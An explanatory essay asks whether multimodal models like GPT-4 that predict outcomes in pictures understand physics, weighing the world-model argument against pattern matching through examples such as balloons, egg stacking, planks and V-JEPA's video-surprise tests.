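# Do multimodal models that predict what will happen in a picture understand physics?

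## What GPT-4 was shown doing with pictures

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes images as well as text. Research papers often call the common kind, which answers in text when a user supplies a photograph and a question about it, a vision-language model, or VLM. Such models can name the objects in a scene, read a chart or explain a joke. They can also answer questions about things the photograph does not show, such as what would happen if somebody sawed through a table leg. Researchers disagree about whether a right answer to such a question shows that the model has some working grasp of how physical things behave, or only that it has absorbed a great deal of writing about them.

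The examples that brought this question to a wide public date from 14 March 2023, when OpenAI announced GPT-4. The earlier models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, had accepted only text. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so its answers don't show what current systems can do. This section still describes GPT-4's answers in detail because people have based large claims on very few of them.

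### The phone adapter and other odd pictures

The best documented example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the question and the full answer. The picture, taken from Reddit, shows a joke product in three panels. One panel shows a smartphone with a VGA connector, the big blue 15-pin plug that used to join computers to monitors, in its charging port. Another shows the packaging, which is labelled "Lightning Cable". Lightning is the small connector that Apple used for charging iPhones. The last panel is a close-up of the plug.

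GPT-4 was asked to describe the image panel by panel and explain what was funny about it. Its description went through the panels in order and included the small Lightning connector on the end of the VGA plug, which is easy to miss. It attributed the humour to "the absurdity of plugging a large, outdated VGA connector" into a small modern phone. That explanation depends on the plug's size and age as well as on which objects are present. But GPT-4 did not have to predict what would happen to anything, so the example is at most indirect evidence about whether it understands physics.

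OpenAI's other joke pictures have the same limit. The company reported that chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its steps before it answers, works about as well with images as with text. One example, described on the study site 1Cademy in *Example of GPT-4 Step-by-Step Visual Humor Explanation*, was a comic in which a specialist in statistical learning recommends elaborate theoretical cures for overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The prompt told GPT-4 to explain the joke step by step. *OpenAI's GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things* (Capelouto, 2023) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had GPT-4 explain why a drawing of a squirrel photographing a nut was funny during a livestream on launch day. Brockman also photographed a website sketched in a notebook, and GPT-4 wrote working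 code for it.

GPT-4 could identify what was unusual about a picture that ZME Science (2023) described as a man ironing clothes while attached to the back of a taxi. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4 is a safer and more useful ChatGPT that understands images* (2023) lists more ordinary uses, such as breaking down infographics and summarising scientific graphs.

### Balloons on strings

Only one reported example with a clear description involves predicting a physical consequence. Two days after the launch, Rumage (2023), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-4, Its Most Advanced Language Model Yet*, described an example in which GPT-4 received a picture of balloons filled with helium and had to say what cutting their strings would do. It correctly answered that the balloons would fly away. Rumage gave no source for the example and did not quote the model's words. ZME Science had presented the same case two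 days earlier, but as a hypothetical ("say you upload an image"), and its writer had not yet tried the model. OpenAI also shared at least one prediction example of its own. Leow (2023), in *The New ChatGPT Can Now Understand Images Aside From Mere Text*, mentioned a picture in which a user asks what comes next in "an abstract scenario", but did not describe the scenario.

So the balloons are thinly documented. They are also a good case to think with, because the physics is short. A helium balloon rises because the air it displaces weighs more than the helium and the rubber together. For a balloon of volume $V$ whose skin has mass $m$, the net upward force without a string is

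$$F = (\rho_{\text{air}} - \rho_{\text{He}})\,V g - m g,$$

where $\rho$ stands for density and $g$ for the acceleration due to gravity. A party balloon 30 centimetres across displaces about 14 litres of air. The first term is then enough to lift roughly 14 grams, and the rubber weighs perhaps 3. While someone holds the string, its pull cancels the difference. Cut it and the balloon goes up.

If the same balloon is filled with breath, the gas inside is nearly as dense as the surrounding air, so the balloon's weight makes it sink. The main visible sign of this in a photograph would be the strings. Helium balloons float above whatever anchors their strings, while balloons full of breath hang below the point where someone tied them. A viewer would need a cue like this to work out the outcome from the picture, but would be right about most photographs of balloons on strings just by knowing that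 balloons fly off when people let go of them.

### Chosen examples and closed access

What OpenAI's examples can show depends partly on how they were chosen. In *GPT-4 Vision Refrigerator Demo*, the company's science communicator at the time describes choosing one of them. Benchmark scores bored the public, so the communicator looked for a single picture that anybody would understand at once. Late one night just before the launch, the communicator got hungry, photographed the inside of the refrigerator and asked GPT-4 what to make. The suggestions were sensible, two bosses liked the example, and it went into the launch material and was widely covered in the news. The communicator also knew that some tasks that look simple, such as solving a maze or finding Waldo in a crowd, could be hard for a model because they require it to search the image. Good results on such tasks could require a set-up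 too elaborate for a launch example.

Choosing pictures this way is sensible for a demonstration but not for a test, because nobody outside the company knows how many pictures the staff tried and dropped, so the published ones do not give a success rate. Even the refrigerator answer had a flaw. According to a roundup on eduk8.me, one of the suggested dishes was a wrap, which needs a tortilla, and the fridge did not seem to contain one. The photograph was new, so GPT-4 could not have seen it in training. The tortilla most likely came from the many recipes in its training data, although a cook who assumes a stocked cupboard might make the same suggestion.

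For a little over six months after the launch, almost nobody outside OpenAI could check any of this by asking the balloon question again with a different photograph, or with one detail changed. On its launch page, OpenAI called image input a research preview, closed to the public, and said it was preparing a wider release with a single partner, Be My Eyes, an app for blind people and people with low vision. Image input became generally available only with OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), dated 25 September, which used the name GPT-4V for the model with vision. OpenAI did warn on the launch page that GPT-4 in general could be confidently wrong, and that it sometimes made simple reasoning errors that seemed out of keeping with its competence elsewhere.

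The company did publish measurements alongside the examples, including scores on what it called a narrow suite of academic vision benchmarks. The most telling figures for physics sit in the technical report's table of exam results, where OpenAI compared GPT-4 with a version that had no image input:

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-4 without vision | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Physics 2 (grades 1 to 5) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
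| GRE Quantitative (out of 170) | 163 | 157 | 147 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| AMC 12, for older pupils (out of 150) | 60 | 48 | 30 |

GPT-4 earned the same grade with and without pictures on AP Physics 2, an American exam in college-level physics for high-school students. The grades are coarse, so the images may have helped on single questions without changing the grade. Still, a language model could earn a good physics grade from text alone. With image input, GPT-4 scored lower on one of the two mathematics contests and higher on the other, which looks more like noise than a steady benefit from seeing the diagrams.

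In September 2023, researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published a larger collection of GPT-4V's answers, including explanations of memes and predictions of what would happen next. The predictions are closer to the balloon question, but a next event can follow from custom as easily as from physics. For example, someone who has just laid a table will probably sit down at it. The collection was qualitative, meaning that it presented individual answers for readers to judge rather than scores on a fixed test. In one case, the researchers gave the model a brain scan and asked it to write a report as an expert radiologist, and professionals judged its diagnosis correct. In *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes*, the education company DeepLearning.AI called the examples impressive but cherry-picked, and added that Microsoft had itself noted inconsistent behaviour. Examples of this kind show what GPT-4V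 could do at least once, but give little evidence of how often it could do it, or how.

The scientist and author Gary Marcus made a similar complaint about the launch itself. "It's always easy to make a demo of something," he said in Scientific American's *What the New GPT-4 AI Can Do*. He listed "not really understanding the physical world" among the problems that would limit GPT-4's usefulness if they persisted.

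### How a picture becomes a sentence

OpenAI has never disclosed how GPT-4 handled images. In its technical report, OpenAI described GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model, meaning it used the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. The company withheld the rest of the architecture, along with the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. But most published multimodal models share a common design, and it is reasonable to guess that GPT-4's was broadly similar.

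A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. The software cuts this grid into small squares called patches. A picture 224 pixels on each side, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A neural network called the image encoder converts each list into a vector, a new list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position in the picture. Training makes these vectors represent more useful information than raw colour, for instance that a patch contains part of a string. The encoder receives the patches in one row, from left to right and top to bottom, so it has to learn that a string in one patch continues in the patch below.

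The software converts the question more simply, by splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looking up a vector for each one. The picture and the question now form a single sequence of vectors, which the Transformer processes in many layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from other positions through an operation called attention, which computes how much to take from each. For example, the vector for the word "strings" can take in information from the patches that show strings.

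After the last layer the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the answer so far is "The balloons would", then "fly" might get 0.6, "float" 0.3 and "sink" almost nothing. The software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again to get the next. Writing $v$ for the picture, $q$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

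$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid v, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid v, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Training adjusts the network's internal weights step by step, over an enormous number of documents, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. This lowers the loss $-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid \dots)$. OpenAI confirmed that it first trained a base model for GPT-4 to predict the next word, using public and licensed data. It then adjusted the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to steer the model towards replies that users want. OpenAI says the training of GPT-4V followed the same process and finished in 2022.

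The formula rewards a good guess at the next token, however the network arrives at it. It has no terms for balloons, forces or gravity.

### World models and pattern matching

A network could come to give "fly" a high probability in quite different ways. It might have a world model, which is an internal representation of a situation and how it changes that can be used to work out what would happen. For the photograph, the network's vectors would represent balloons that pull upwards, strings that hold them down, and something equivalent to the rule "take away the restraint and the object moves the way it was pulling". They would not need to contain the equation for lift, since people can make the same prediction without it.

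Or the network might rely on pattern matching, which means answering from regularities in the training data without representing the physical process asked about. Stories, safety notices and children's books all describe what balloons do when someone lets go of them. A network that had learned how strongly "balloons", "string" and "cut" go with "fly away" could produce the right sentence once it had recognised the objects. This differs from looking up a stored answer. Jonathan May, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Scientific American that "there isn't a database of answers that these models are pulling from". A pattern can be quite abstract and can cover new photographs, but it doesn't represent the balloons' lift or the string holding them down.

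Language models could write sentences like this before they could accept pictures. *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022) reports answers from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that took only text. One answer was that if a table disappears, the vase will fall to the ground, which is as good a physical prediction as the one about the balloons. Other answers were inconsistent or wrong. When asked which of two balls would bounce away, GPT-3 answered the light ball in one version of the question, the ball with more mass in another, and both balls in a third. Another answer was that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. These mistakes are not evidence against GPT-4, which was a much better model. The correct answer about the vase matters more here, because it shows that a model can make this kind of prediction without a picture.

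Early accounts of GPT-4 differed on whether it was reasoning. Rumage presented the balloon answer as a logical deduction from the image, and ZME Science wrote that the model could "reason" its way to it. Annette Vee, who studies writing and computation at the University of Pittsburgh, thought that explaining a funny image took an understanding of its context. But she warned in Scientific American that underneath GPT-4's fluent language "it's not reasoning in any way similar to the way that humans do". None of them could examine the model's internals, and both views could be partly right, since a network might represent where the strings run and still fill in the rest from patterns in its training data.

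GPT-4 may have represented what was holding the balloons down and worked out what would happen if that were removed, or it may have recognised balloons and strings and continued with what people usually write about them. Both explanations predict the same words for the balloon photograph.

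## The case that correct predictions reveal an internal world model

OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next token, with no explicit physics objective. People who credit such models with a world model argue that none is needed, because a network can't become very good at predicting text about the world without representing that world. They also argue that if a model is right about a scene it has never encountered, it can't be repeating a stored answer.

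### From predicting words to representing the world

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument from training in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, on 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4's launch. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he granted that next-word training may look like "just learning statistical correlations in text". But he said that a network that compresses those correlations really well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". NVIDIA's report of the talk, *AI Opener* (2023), also quotes his phrase "a projection of the world". A projection loses a lot of information, as a shadow does, but enough shadows from different angles determine an object's shape.

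Sutskever's example was a detective novel. On the last page the detective is about to name the murderer, and the network has to predict the name. Knowing how such books usually go narrows the choice to the main characters. To do much better, the network has to use the clues.

A little probability theory makes the argument more exact. Let $c$ be the text so far, $y$ the next token and $s$ the state of affairs behind the text, such as who committed the murder or whether a balloon holds helium. Then

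$$P(y \mid c) = \sum_s P(s \mid c)\,P(y \mid s, c).$$

A network reaches the lowest possible loss when its probabilities equal the true ones on the left. They must then match the probabilities reached by a reader who works out which states are likely and what a writer would put next in each. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

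He thought this held even for things people learn by looking. A network that has only read text, he told Huang, will learn that red is more like orange than like blue, because visual facts gradually find their way into writing. A network can learn such facts faster from pictures, along with some that text doesn't capture. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment on colour by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a text-only model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when they had scrambled the pairs at random. When they changed every pair but kept the distances between colours the same, so that memorised codes wouldn't help, the model scored 36%. These scores are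 far from mastery, but they are hard to explain unless the model had learned something about how colours are arranged.

Sébastien Bubeck, who led a Microsoft team that tested GPT-4 before its release, took the argument further in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023). He noted that networks trained to label photographs develop edge detectors in their early layers without being trained to find edges. He suggested that with data as varied as GPT-4's, "the only latent structure that unifies all of this data is intelligence". In a small experiment, his group trained one network on systems of equations with three variables, and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first could not solve systems with four variables, but the second could solve systems with four and five. Bubeck took this to mean that varied data pushes a network towards general methods, but he called his larger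 claim only a reasonable hypothesis.

The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this process with how the brain learns. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain acquires a world model by constantly predicting its next sensation and correcting its errors. If the theory is right, at least one kind of network develops a world model by learning to predict.

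The weakness of this argument is that the equation describes a perfect predictor. Real training lowers the average loss over all tokens, and very few of them depend on physics. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on whether something tips over, and that representing the forces would raise the probability of the right word from 0.5 to 0.9. The loss on that token would fall by $\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$, which is a reduction of about 0.000006 per token over the whole training set. Many other improvements would lower the loss more. A heuristic, or rule of thumb that works in common cases and fails outside them, might also achieve most of this reduction without representing forces. So the argument gives good reason to expect some representation of the world, and more of it as prediction improves, but it can't establish whether a particular model represents the pull on a string. Testing whether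 a model's answers about physics improve as loss falls, even in scenes where the usual heuristic fails, would provide some evidence.

The nearest thing to a proof concerns agents, systems that act to reach goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it performs close enough to optimally across a varied enough set of goals. Roughly, good choices reveal what the agent knows. Suppose an agent can bet that a sticky lever will work at least $k$ times in ten pulls, or bet that it won't. If it nearly always picks the better bet, the value of $k$ at which it switches shows about how often the lever works. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

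A few correct answers about photographs fall far short of that standard. The theorem also uses "contain" in a weak sense, meaning only that someone could reconstruct the environment from the agent's choices. The same would be true of a giant table listing the best choice in every case. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model more strictly, by what happens inside the network. They point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program had a model of the game.

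### Nine eggs and a laptop

Bubeck's team wanted questions that GPT-4 could not have seen, which ruled out standard tests. Google had hidden a code in one of its benchmark collections so that people could tell whether a model had trained on the collection, and Bubeck said that GPT-4 could reproduce the code. So his team made up odd tasks instead.

A stacking puzzle has become the standard example of physical common sense in GPT-4. In This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, broadcast in June 2023, Bubeck recalled telling the model that he had a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and asking how to stack them stably. He gave it no picture, and the programme's reporter, David Kestenbaum, said this early version of GPT-4 had learned only from words. The older ChatGPT had suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying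 the book flat on a table or the floor, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square with space between them, and then adding the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail, which would sit on the bottle cap with its point facing up. According to a New York Times report in Deccan Herald, GPT-4 also warned against cracking the eggs.

"Like this is absolutely the right answer," Bubeck told the programme. "And this is not online." His team's paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), presented the egg grid as a sign of common sense, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Researchers Claim ChatGPT AI Is Showing Signs Of Human Reasoning*. Based on this and many other tasks, the paper concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence" (quoted in Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks'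 of human-level performance*). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a machine that can do anything a human brain can.

GPT-4's answer is good, though not as good as Bubeck made it sound. The order of the stack is sensible, but only some of the details are right. GPT-4 wrote that the eggs would spread the weight evenly, but a rigid laptop would rest mainly on the three tallest. A laptop and a full bottle together weigh perhaps 2.5 kilograms, so each of those eggs would carry about 0.8 kilograms, which an egg can usually bear. Rolling is the bigger problem, because eggs roll on a smooth book cover and leaving space between them doesn't stop them. GPT-4 also wrote that the laptop would "fit snugly within the boundaries of the book and the eggs", though most laptops are bigger than most books.

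Outsiders could not repeat the test on the same system, because Microsoft had used an early version that OpenAI never released. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that the paper was an example of companies turning the research format into "PR pitches". He pointed out that the researchers acknowledge in the introduction that their approach is subjective and informal. The paper is still a fair source for the world-model argument, because they aimed to rule out memorised answers.

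### Four steps from an answer to a world model

Whether it starts from eggs or from balloons, the inference goes like this:

1. The scene is new to the model.
2. The model's answer is correct and specific to that scene.
3. There are far too many possible scenes for stored answers to cover.
4. So the best explanation is that the model represents the objects and how they behave.

Yetman argues that when language models in general succeed on unfamiliar inputs, this strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that they aren't just retrieving stored answers. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12, but a system that represents numbers and has a method for combining them can work it out.

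Outsiders find it hard to establish that a scene is new to a model. The test image, or text about it, may have been in the training data, a problem called contamination. Microsoft did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, so Bubeck could only judge what was online. Even a new question can have a familiar solution. In a common classroom experiment, children pile books on eggshells to test how strong the shells are, so GPT-4 did not have to invent the idea of resting a flat load on spaced eggs. A correct answer would be better evidence if the scene was set up after the model's training ended and had no familiar solution. The egg question no longer works as a test, because many news stories have printed it with the answer.

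The balloon answer is not very specific, because it fits most photographs of balloons on strings. A better test would use a minimal pair, two items that differ in one detail that reverses the correct answer. For example, one photograph could show balloons floating above a child's hand, and the other could show the same balloons hanging below it. If a model predicts that the balloons will fly away in both, it has not based its answer on the scene. GPT-4's egg answer was more specific, since a square grid only works for certain numbers of eggs, but it was only one success.

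Stored answers can't cover every scene. A thousand kinds of household object make about 8 trillion different sets of five. In the conversation recorded in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, Huang mentioned an estimate that the world has between 4 and 20 trillion useful tokens of text to train on, so even a one-word answer for every set would take up much of that text. But a model could use a simple rule instead of storing answers or representing physics. The rule "put broad flat things at the bottom and small pointed things at the top" yields a decent stack for a large share of those sets. To find out whether a model depends on this rule, a tester needs scenes where the rule fails. For example, an exercise ball is bigger than a bucket, but the ball has to go on top or it will roll away.

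Yetman considers a related objection, that language models retrieve answers approximately, by grouping similar inputs together. A translation program of this kind could translate "kitty" as *chaton* without having encountered the word, because "kitty" shares pairs of letters with "kitten". Yetman replies that the groups are themselves representations of features of the input, so approximate retrieval is one way for representation to work. The reply is sound but gives the world-model view little support, because a program that represents pairs of letters need not represent anything about cats. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the wider world, as the world-model view requires, or only features of text.

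That leaves the claim that a world model is the best explanation. How far an answer supports it depends on how much more likely the answer is if the model has a world model than if it relies on pattern matching. Write $W$ for the world model, $M$ for pattern matching and $A$ for the answer. Then

$$\frac{P(W \mid A)}{P(M \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid W)}{P(A \mid M)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(M)}.$$

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a system with a world model would get the launch photograph right 95% of the time, and a pattern matcher 90%. A right answer then multiplies the odds that the system has a world model by only 1.06. If the figures for the balloons hanging below the hand were 80% and 10%, a right answer would multiply those odds by 8. This is why a few well-chosen scenes can be better evidence than a large collection of ordinary ones.

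Defenders can also argue that a model doesn't need to simulate the whole scene to have a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of an environment. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes facts that a model fixes during training from a record that it updates as it processes new input, and calls the ability to keep such a record "state-of-the-world understanding". Its main evidence comes from a network trained on moves in a board game. In the balloon photograph, the model can rely on training for the fact that helium rises, but it has to get the state of these particular strings from the picture.

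Correct answers alone can't show that a model keeps such a record. Researchers would have to find the record in the network's activations, change it from "tied" to "loose", and see whether the answer changes to match. Changing the record matters as much as finding it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that prediction alone can produce internal representations that track the world, but cautions that a model may hold readable information without using it.

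### Could the picture have become a caption?

The answer to the egg question is evidence for the world-model view, since it drew on shapes, fragility and support that weren't mentioned in the question. But the question came without a picture, so the answer also weakens the evidence from pictures. A model that can do this from words alone might take very little from a photograph. It could reduce the picture to something like the caption "helium balloons on strings" and get the rest from what it had learned by reading. GPT-3's answer about the falling vase shows that an older model without vision could already predict an outcome from a description using what it had learned by reading.

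This caption-then-reason hypothesis can hold even if the model never writes a caption. The network's vectors need only contain, by the time the picture affects the answer, roughly the information a short description would give about which objects are present and how they relate to each other in everyday terms.

A model that worked this way could still have a world model. People often predict physical events from descriptions, for example when they hear over the phone that a ladder is standing on ice. The definition in *Beyond World Models* (2025) covers objects, their states and the rules of change, and it does not require the information to come from a camera. If the language half of the model represents the balloons, what holds them and what happens on release, it has a world model built from a sparse description. If it only adds the words that usually come next, both steps are pattern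 matching.

Li and colleagues' definition gives a stricter way to judge this. In their set-up, a world in state $w$ produces an input $\alpha(w)$, such as a photograph, and the first part of the network turns that input into activations $f_1(\alpha(w))$. The network contains a world model if some simple function $g$ can read a simplified state $\varphi(w)$, such as "tied" or "loose", off the activations:

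$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w).$$

A state counts as learned only if it is harder to read from the input than from the network's activations. A network that starts from pixels meets this requirement, because no simple function of raw pixel values shows whether a string is tied. In the caption-then-reason route, the language half starts from a caption, and if the caption includes the word "tied", recovering that fact from the activations doesn't show that the language half learned it. The language half then only has to work out what happens when the string is cut, and Li and colleagues deliberately leave change out of their definition. The route as a whole could therefore satisfy their condition even if its language half had no grasp of physics. It should count as a world model in the fuller sense only if the language half also gets the consequences right when the usual continuation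 would be wrong.

One way to test the hypothesis is to have one model describe a picture and give only the description to a second model that can't see the picture. If the second model predicts the outcome as well as a model that sees the picture, the picture has contributed no more than its description. The two models' predictions should differ when the outcome depends on something people rarely put into words. For example, someone might describe a picture as "a mug near the edge of a table" without saying whether more than half of the mug's base is over the edge, which determines whether it falls.

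## The case that the answers are pattern matching

People who doubt that correct answers about pictures come from a world model have two independent reasons. The first is that predicting tokens may teach a network enough heuristics to handle familiar scenes without representing the scenes themselves. The second is that text and still pictures may contain too little information for any network to learn how things move. The first argument applies to every kind of training data, including video, while the second would be wrong if a model learned good physics from books.

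### Rules that cover the usual cases

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, makes the heuristics argument in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025). He starts from the same training objective as Sutskever but draws the opposite conclusion. Training keeps whatever helps predict the next token, so if "something easier to learn than a world model" predicts it well enough, the network will probably learn that instead.

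Spiegel's example is the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". It is grammatical, but people reject it because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system that had never perceived either could also reject it, by putting each noun in its own grammatical category and learning a rule that allows apples in fridges but not the reverse. It would need an enormous number of such rules, but it could learn them from an enormous body of text. Spiegel conjectures that language models do something like this with far more abstract rules. He calls the result a model of syntax, by which he means a model of how words go together. He also doubts that adding pictures fixes this limitation, because multimodal models usually join separately trained parts, and the vectors those parts share need not form a coherent concept of a fridge.

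The same approach works for physical predictions. A program with the rule "unsupported things fall" could detect a vase on a table in a picture, read in the question that somebody removes the table, and answer that the vase falls. It would be right about vases on tables, books on shelves and cats on chairs without storing any weights or distances.

Suppose a two-metre plank lies across three trestles, which stand 0.2, 0.8 and 1.8 metres from its left end. The plank's centre of mass is at 1 metre, and the plank stays up as long as that point lies between two of the trestles. If somebody removes the left or the middle trestle, the plank stays up, but if they remove the right one, it tips. A program that predicts a fall whenever a support is removed is therefore wrong in two of the three cases. Tests such as DominoBench check current models for this kind of failure by varying the quantity that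 determines the outcome.

Spiegel also cites research on a network that learned the board game Othello from only lists of legal moves. Researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activations, which many people took as evidence of a world model. But a later analysis found that the network had learned rules that don't hold in every game. One was that if B4 doesn't appear before A4 in the list, then B4 is empty. This rule gives the wrong board when a player takes A4 early and B4 much later. Othello is also an easy case because the moves fully determine the board, while a written description of a kitchen leaves out most of what is in it.

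### When the rules add up

The usual reply is that a large enough set of interacting heuristics may be hard to tell from a model. The plank shows why. Somebody could patch the program with a second rule, "a plank stays up if trestles remain on both sides of its middle", and it would get all three cases right. Then put a 10-kilogram tub of paint on the 6-kilogram plank, 0.1 metres from the left end, and take away the left trestle. The combined centre of mass is now at

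$$x = \frac{\sum_i m_i x_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \frac{6 \times 1.0 + 10 \times 0.1}{6 + 10} \approx 0.44 \text{ metres},$$

which is outside the remaining trestles, so the plank tips and the patched program is wrong again. Another patch could deal with heavy things near the ends. After enough patches, which would have to share information about weights and positions, the program would give the same answers as the formula. It would then be odd to insist that it had no model of the plank.

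Rules aren't always easier to learn, either. A thousand kinds of object make 999,000 ordered pairs such as "X is in Y". A network could learn a rule for each pair, or it could learn a thousand sizes and compare them. If the data is varied enough, learning the sizes is easier. So Spiegel's premise, that training favours whatever is easiest, implies that networks will learn crude rules where exceptions are rare and something closer to a model where they are common.

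Spiegel acknowledges that one can argue it doesn't matter how a model makes its predictions, but he is suspicious of rules that fit the training data better than they fit the world the data came from. That suspicion seems right, and it turns a dispute about definitions into one that experiments can settle. The plank with the paint is a better test for this than the vase on the table.

### LeCun's argument about data

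Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, had a different complaint: he worried about which data the statistics came from. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* (2022), the interviewer suggested that filling in blanks is only statistics. LeCun called such discussions pointless and said it was quite possible that "intelligence is just statistics".

LeCun began by pointing out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, because they already know that turning the wheel towards a cliff will send the car over the edge. A system without that background knowledge would have to go over the cliff thousands of times. Babies acquire the knowledge in their first months, mostly by watching, since they can hardly act. LeCun proposed training machines in a similar way, by showing them part of a video, having them predict what happens next, and then showing them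 what did happen. He said that nobody had really succeeded in this yet. A language model can score every word in its vocabulary, but there is no such list of possible next frames.

In the same interview, LeCun gave an example that people have held against him since. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however large it became.

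GPT-3, which already existed when he gave the example, correctly answered the similar question about the vase. Chatbots were answering the table question correctly by 2023, although the evidence is informal demonstrations and nobody seems to have published a systematic test. By then the question had also been in a popular podcast, so a chatbot could have answered correctly because the question was in its training data. Language models still got similar questions wrong for a while. When GPT-4o was current, Freethink described a puzzle that they often got wrong, in which someone puts a tomato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down to inspect it, and turns it back. The model has to say how many vegetables are left on the plate.

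The table question was also a poor test of physics, because a model could answer it correctly by knowing only the heuristic that things on a table move with the table. The heuristic holds only if friction can accelerate the object as fast as the table, which requires $a \le \mu g$, where $a$ is the table's acceleration and $\mu$ the coefficient of friction. For a mug with $\mu = 0.4$, the limit is about 3.9 metres per second squared. Above that, the table slides out from under the mug, as the cloth does in the tablecloth trick.

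LeCun's later examples were more about doing tasks than answering questions. In *Yann Lecun*, a March 2024 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he observed that computers couldn't learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher as any ten-year-old can. He also reckons, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, that a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has taken in as much data by sight as the biggest language model has from text. The arithmetic is plausible. If a model trains on 20 trillion tokens of about 4 bytes each, the child's eyes would have to deliver 1.4 million bytes per second to match it. But the amount of data is a weak guide to what anyone can learn from it, since a child can take in plenty of bytes by staring at a wall and learn little, and a single sentence can report that glass breaks.

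In November 2025 LeCun told Meta that he was leaving, and he went on to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris with a reported $1 billion. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a conference in July 2026 that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, because their strength is handling sequences of symbols. A month earlier, ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quoted his definition of a world model as something that allows an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". He said in 2022 that such a model should take actions as input, so his position has changed little. His definition is narrower than the one used here, because it excludes models that only answer questions about photographs, which take no physical actions.

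### Training on video and measuring surprise

If LeCun is right, a model trained to predict video should pick up intuitive physics, the ability to judge without formulas whether things will fall, tip, roll or collide. Meta built such a model, V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture). It avoids the problem of endless possible next frames by predicting vectors computed from the video instead of pixels. During training, the software hides blocks of a video. An encoder turns the visible part into vectors, and a second network, the predictor, uses them to estimate the vectors that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes for the hidden part. This trains the encoder to keep what is predictable and drop fine detail.

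Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA with a method from research on infants. LeCun is one of the authors. Babies tend to look longer at an event that breaks their expectations, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The researchers replaced looking time with prediction error:

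$$S = \lVert\, p(f(x_{\text{past}})) - f^{*}(x_{\text{future}}) \,\rVert_1$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $f^{*}$ is its slowly updated copy, and $p$ is the predictor. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The researchers call $S$ surprise. They showed V-JEPA videos in pairs, one possible and one impossible, and counted a pair as correct if $S$ was higher for the impossible one. Chance level, the score from guessing, is 50%.

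V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, and 66% and 62% on two other collections, GRASP and InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than networks with random weights. On the private part of IntPhys, V-JEPA matched or beat people recruited online on every property tested. A version trained on only 128 hours of video still scored above 70% on IntPhys.

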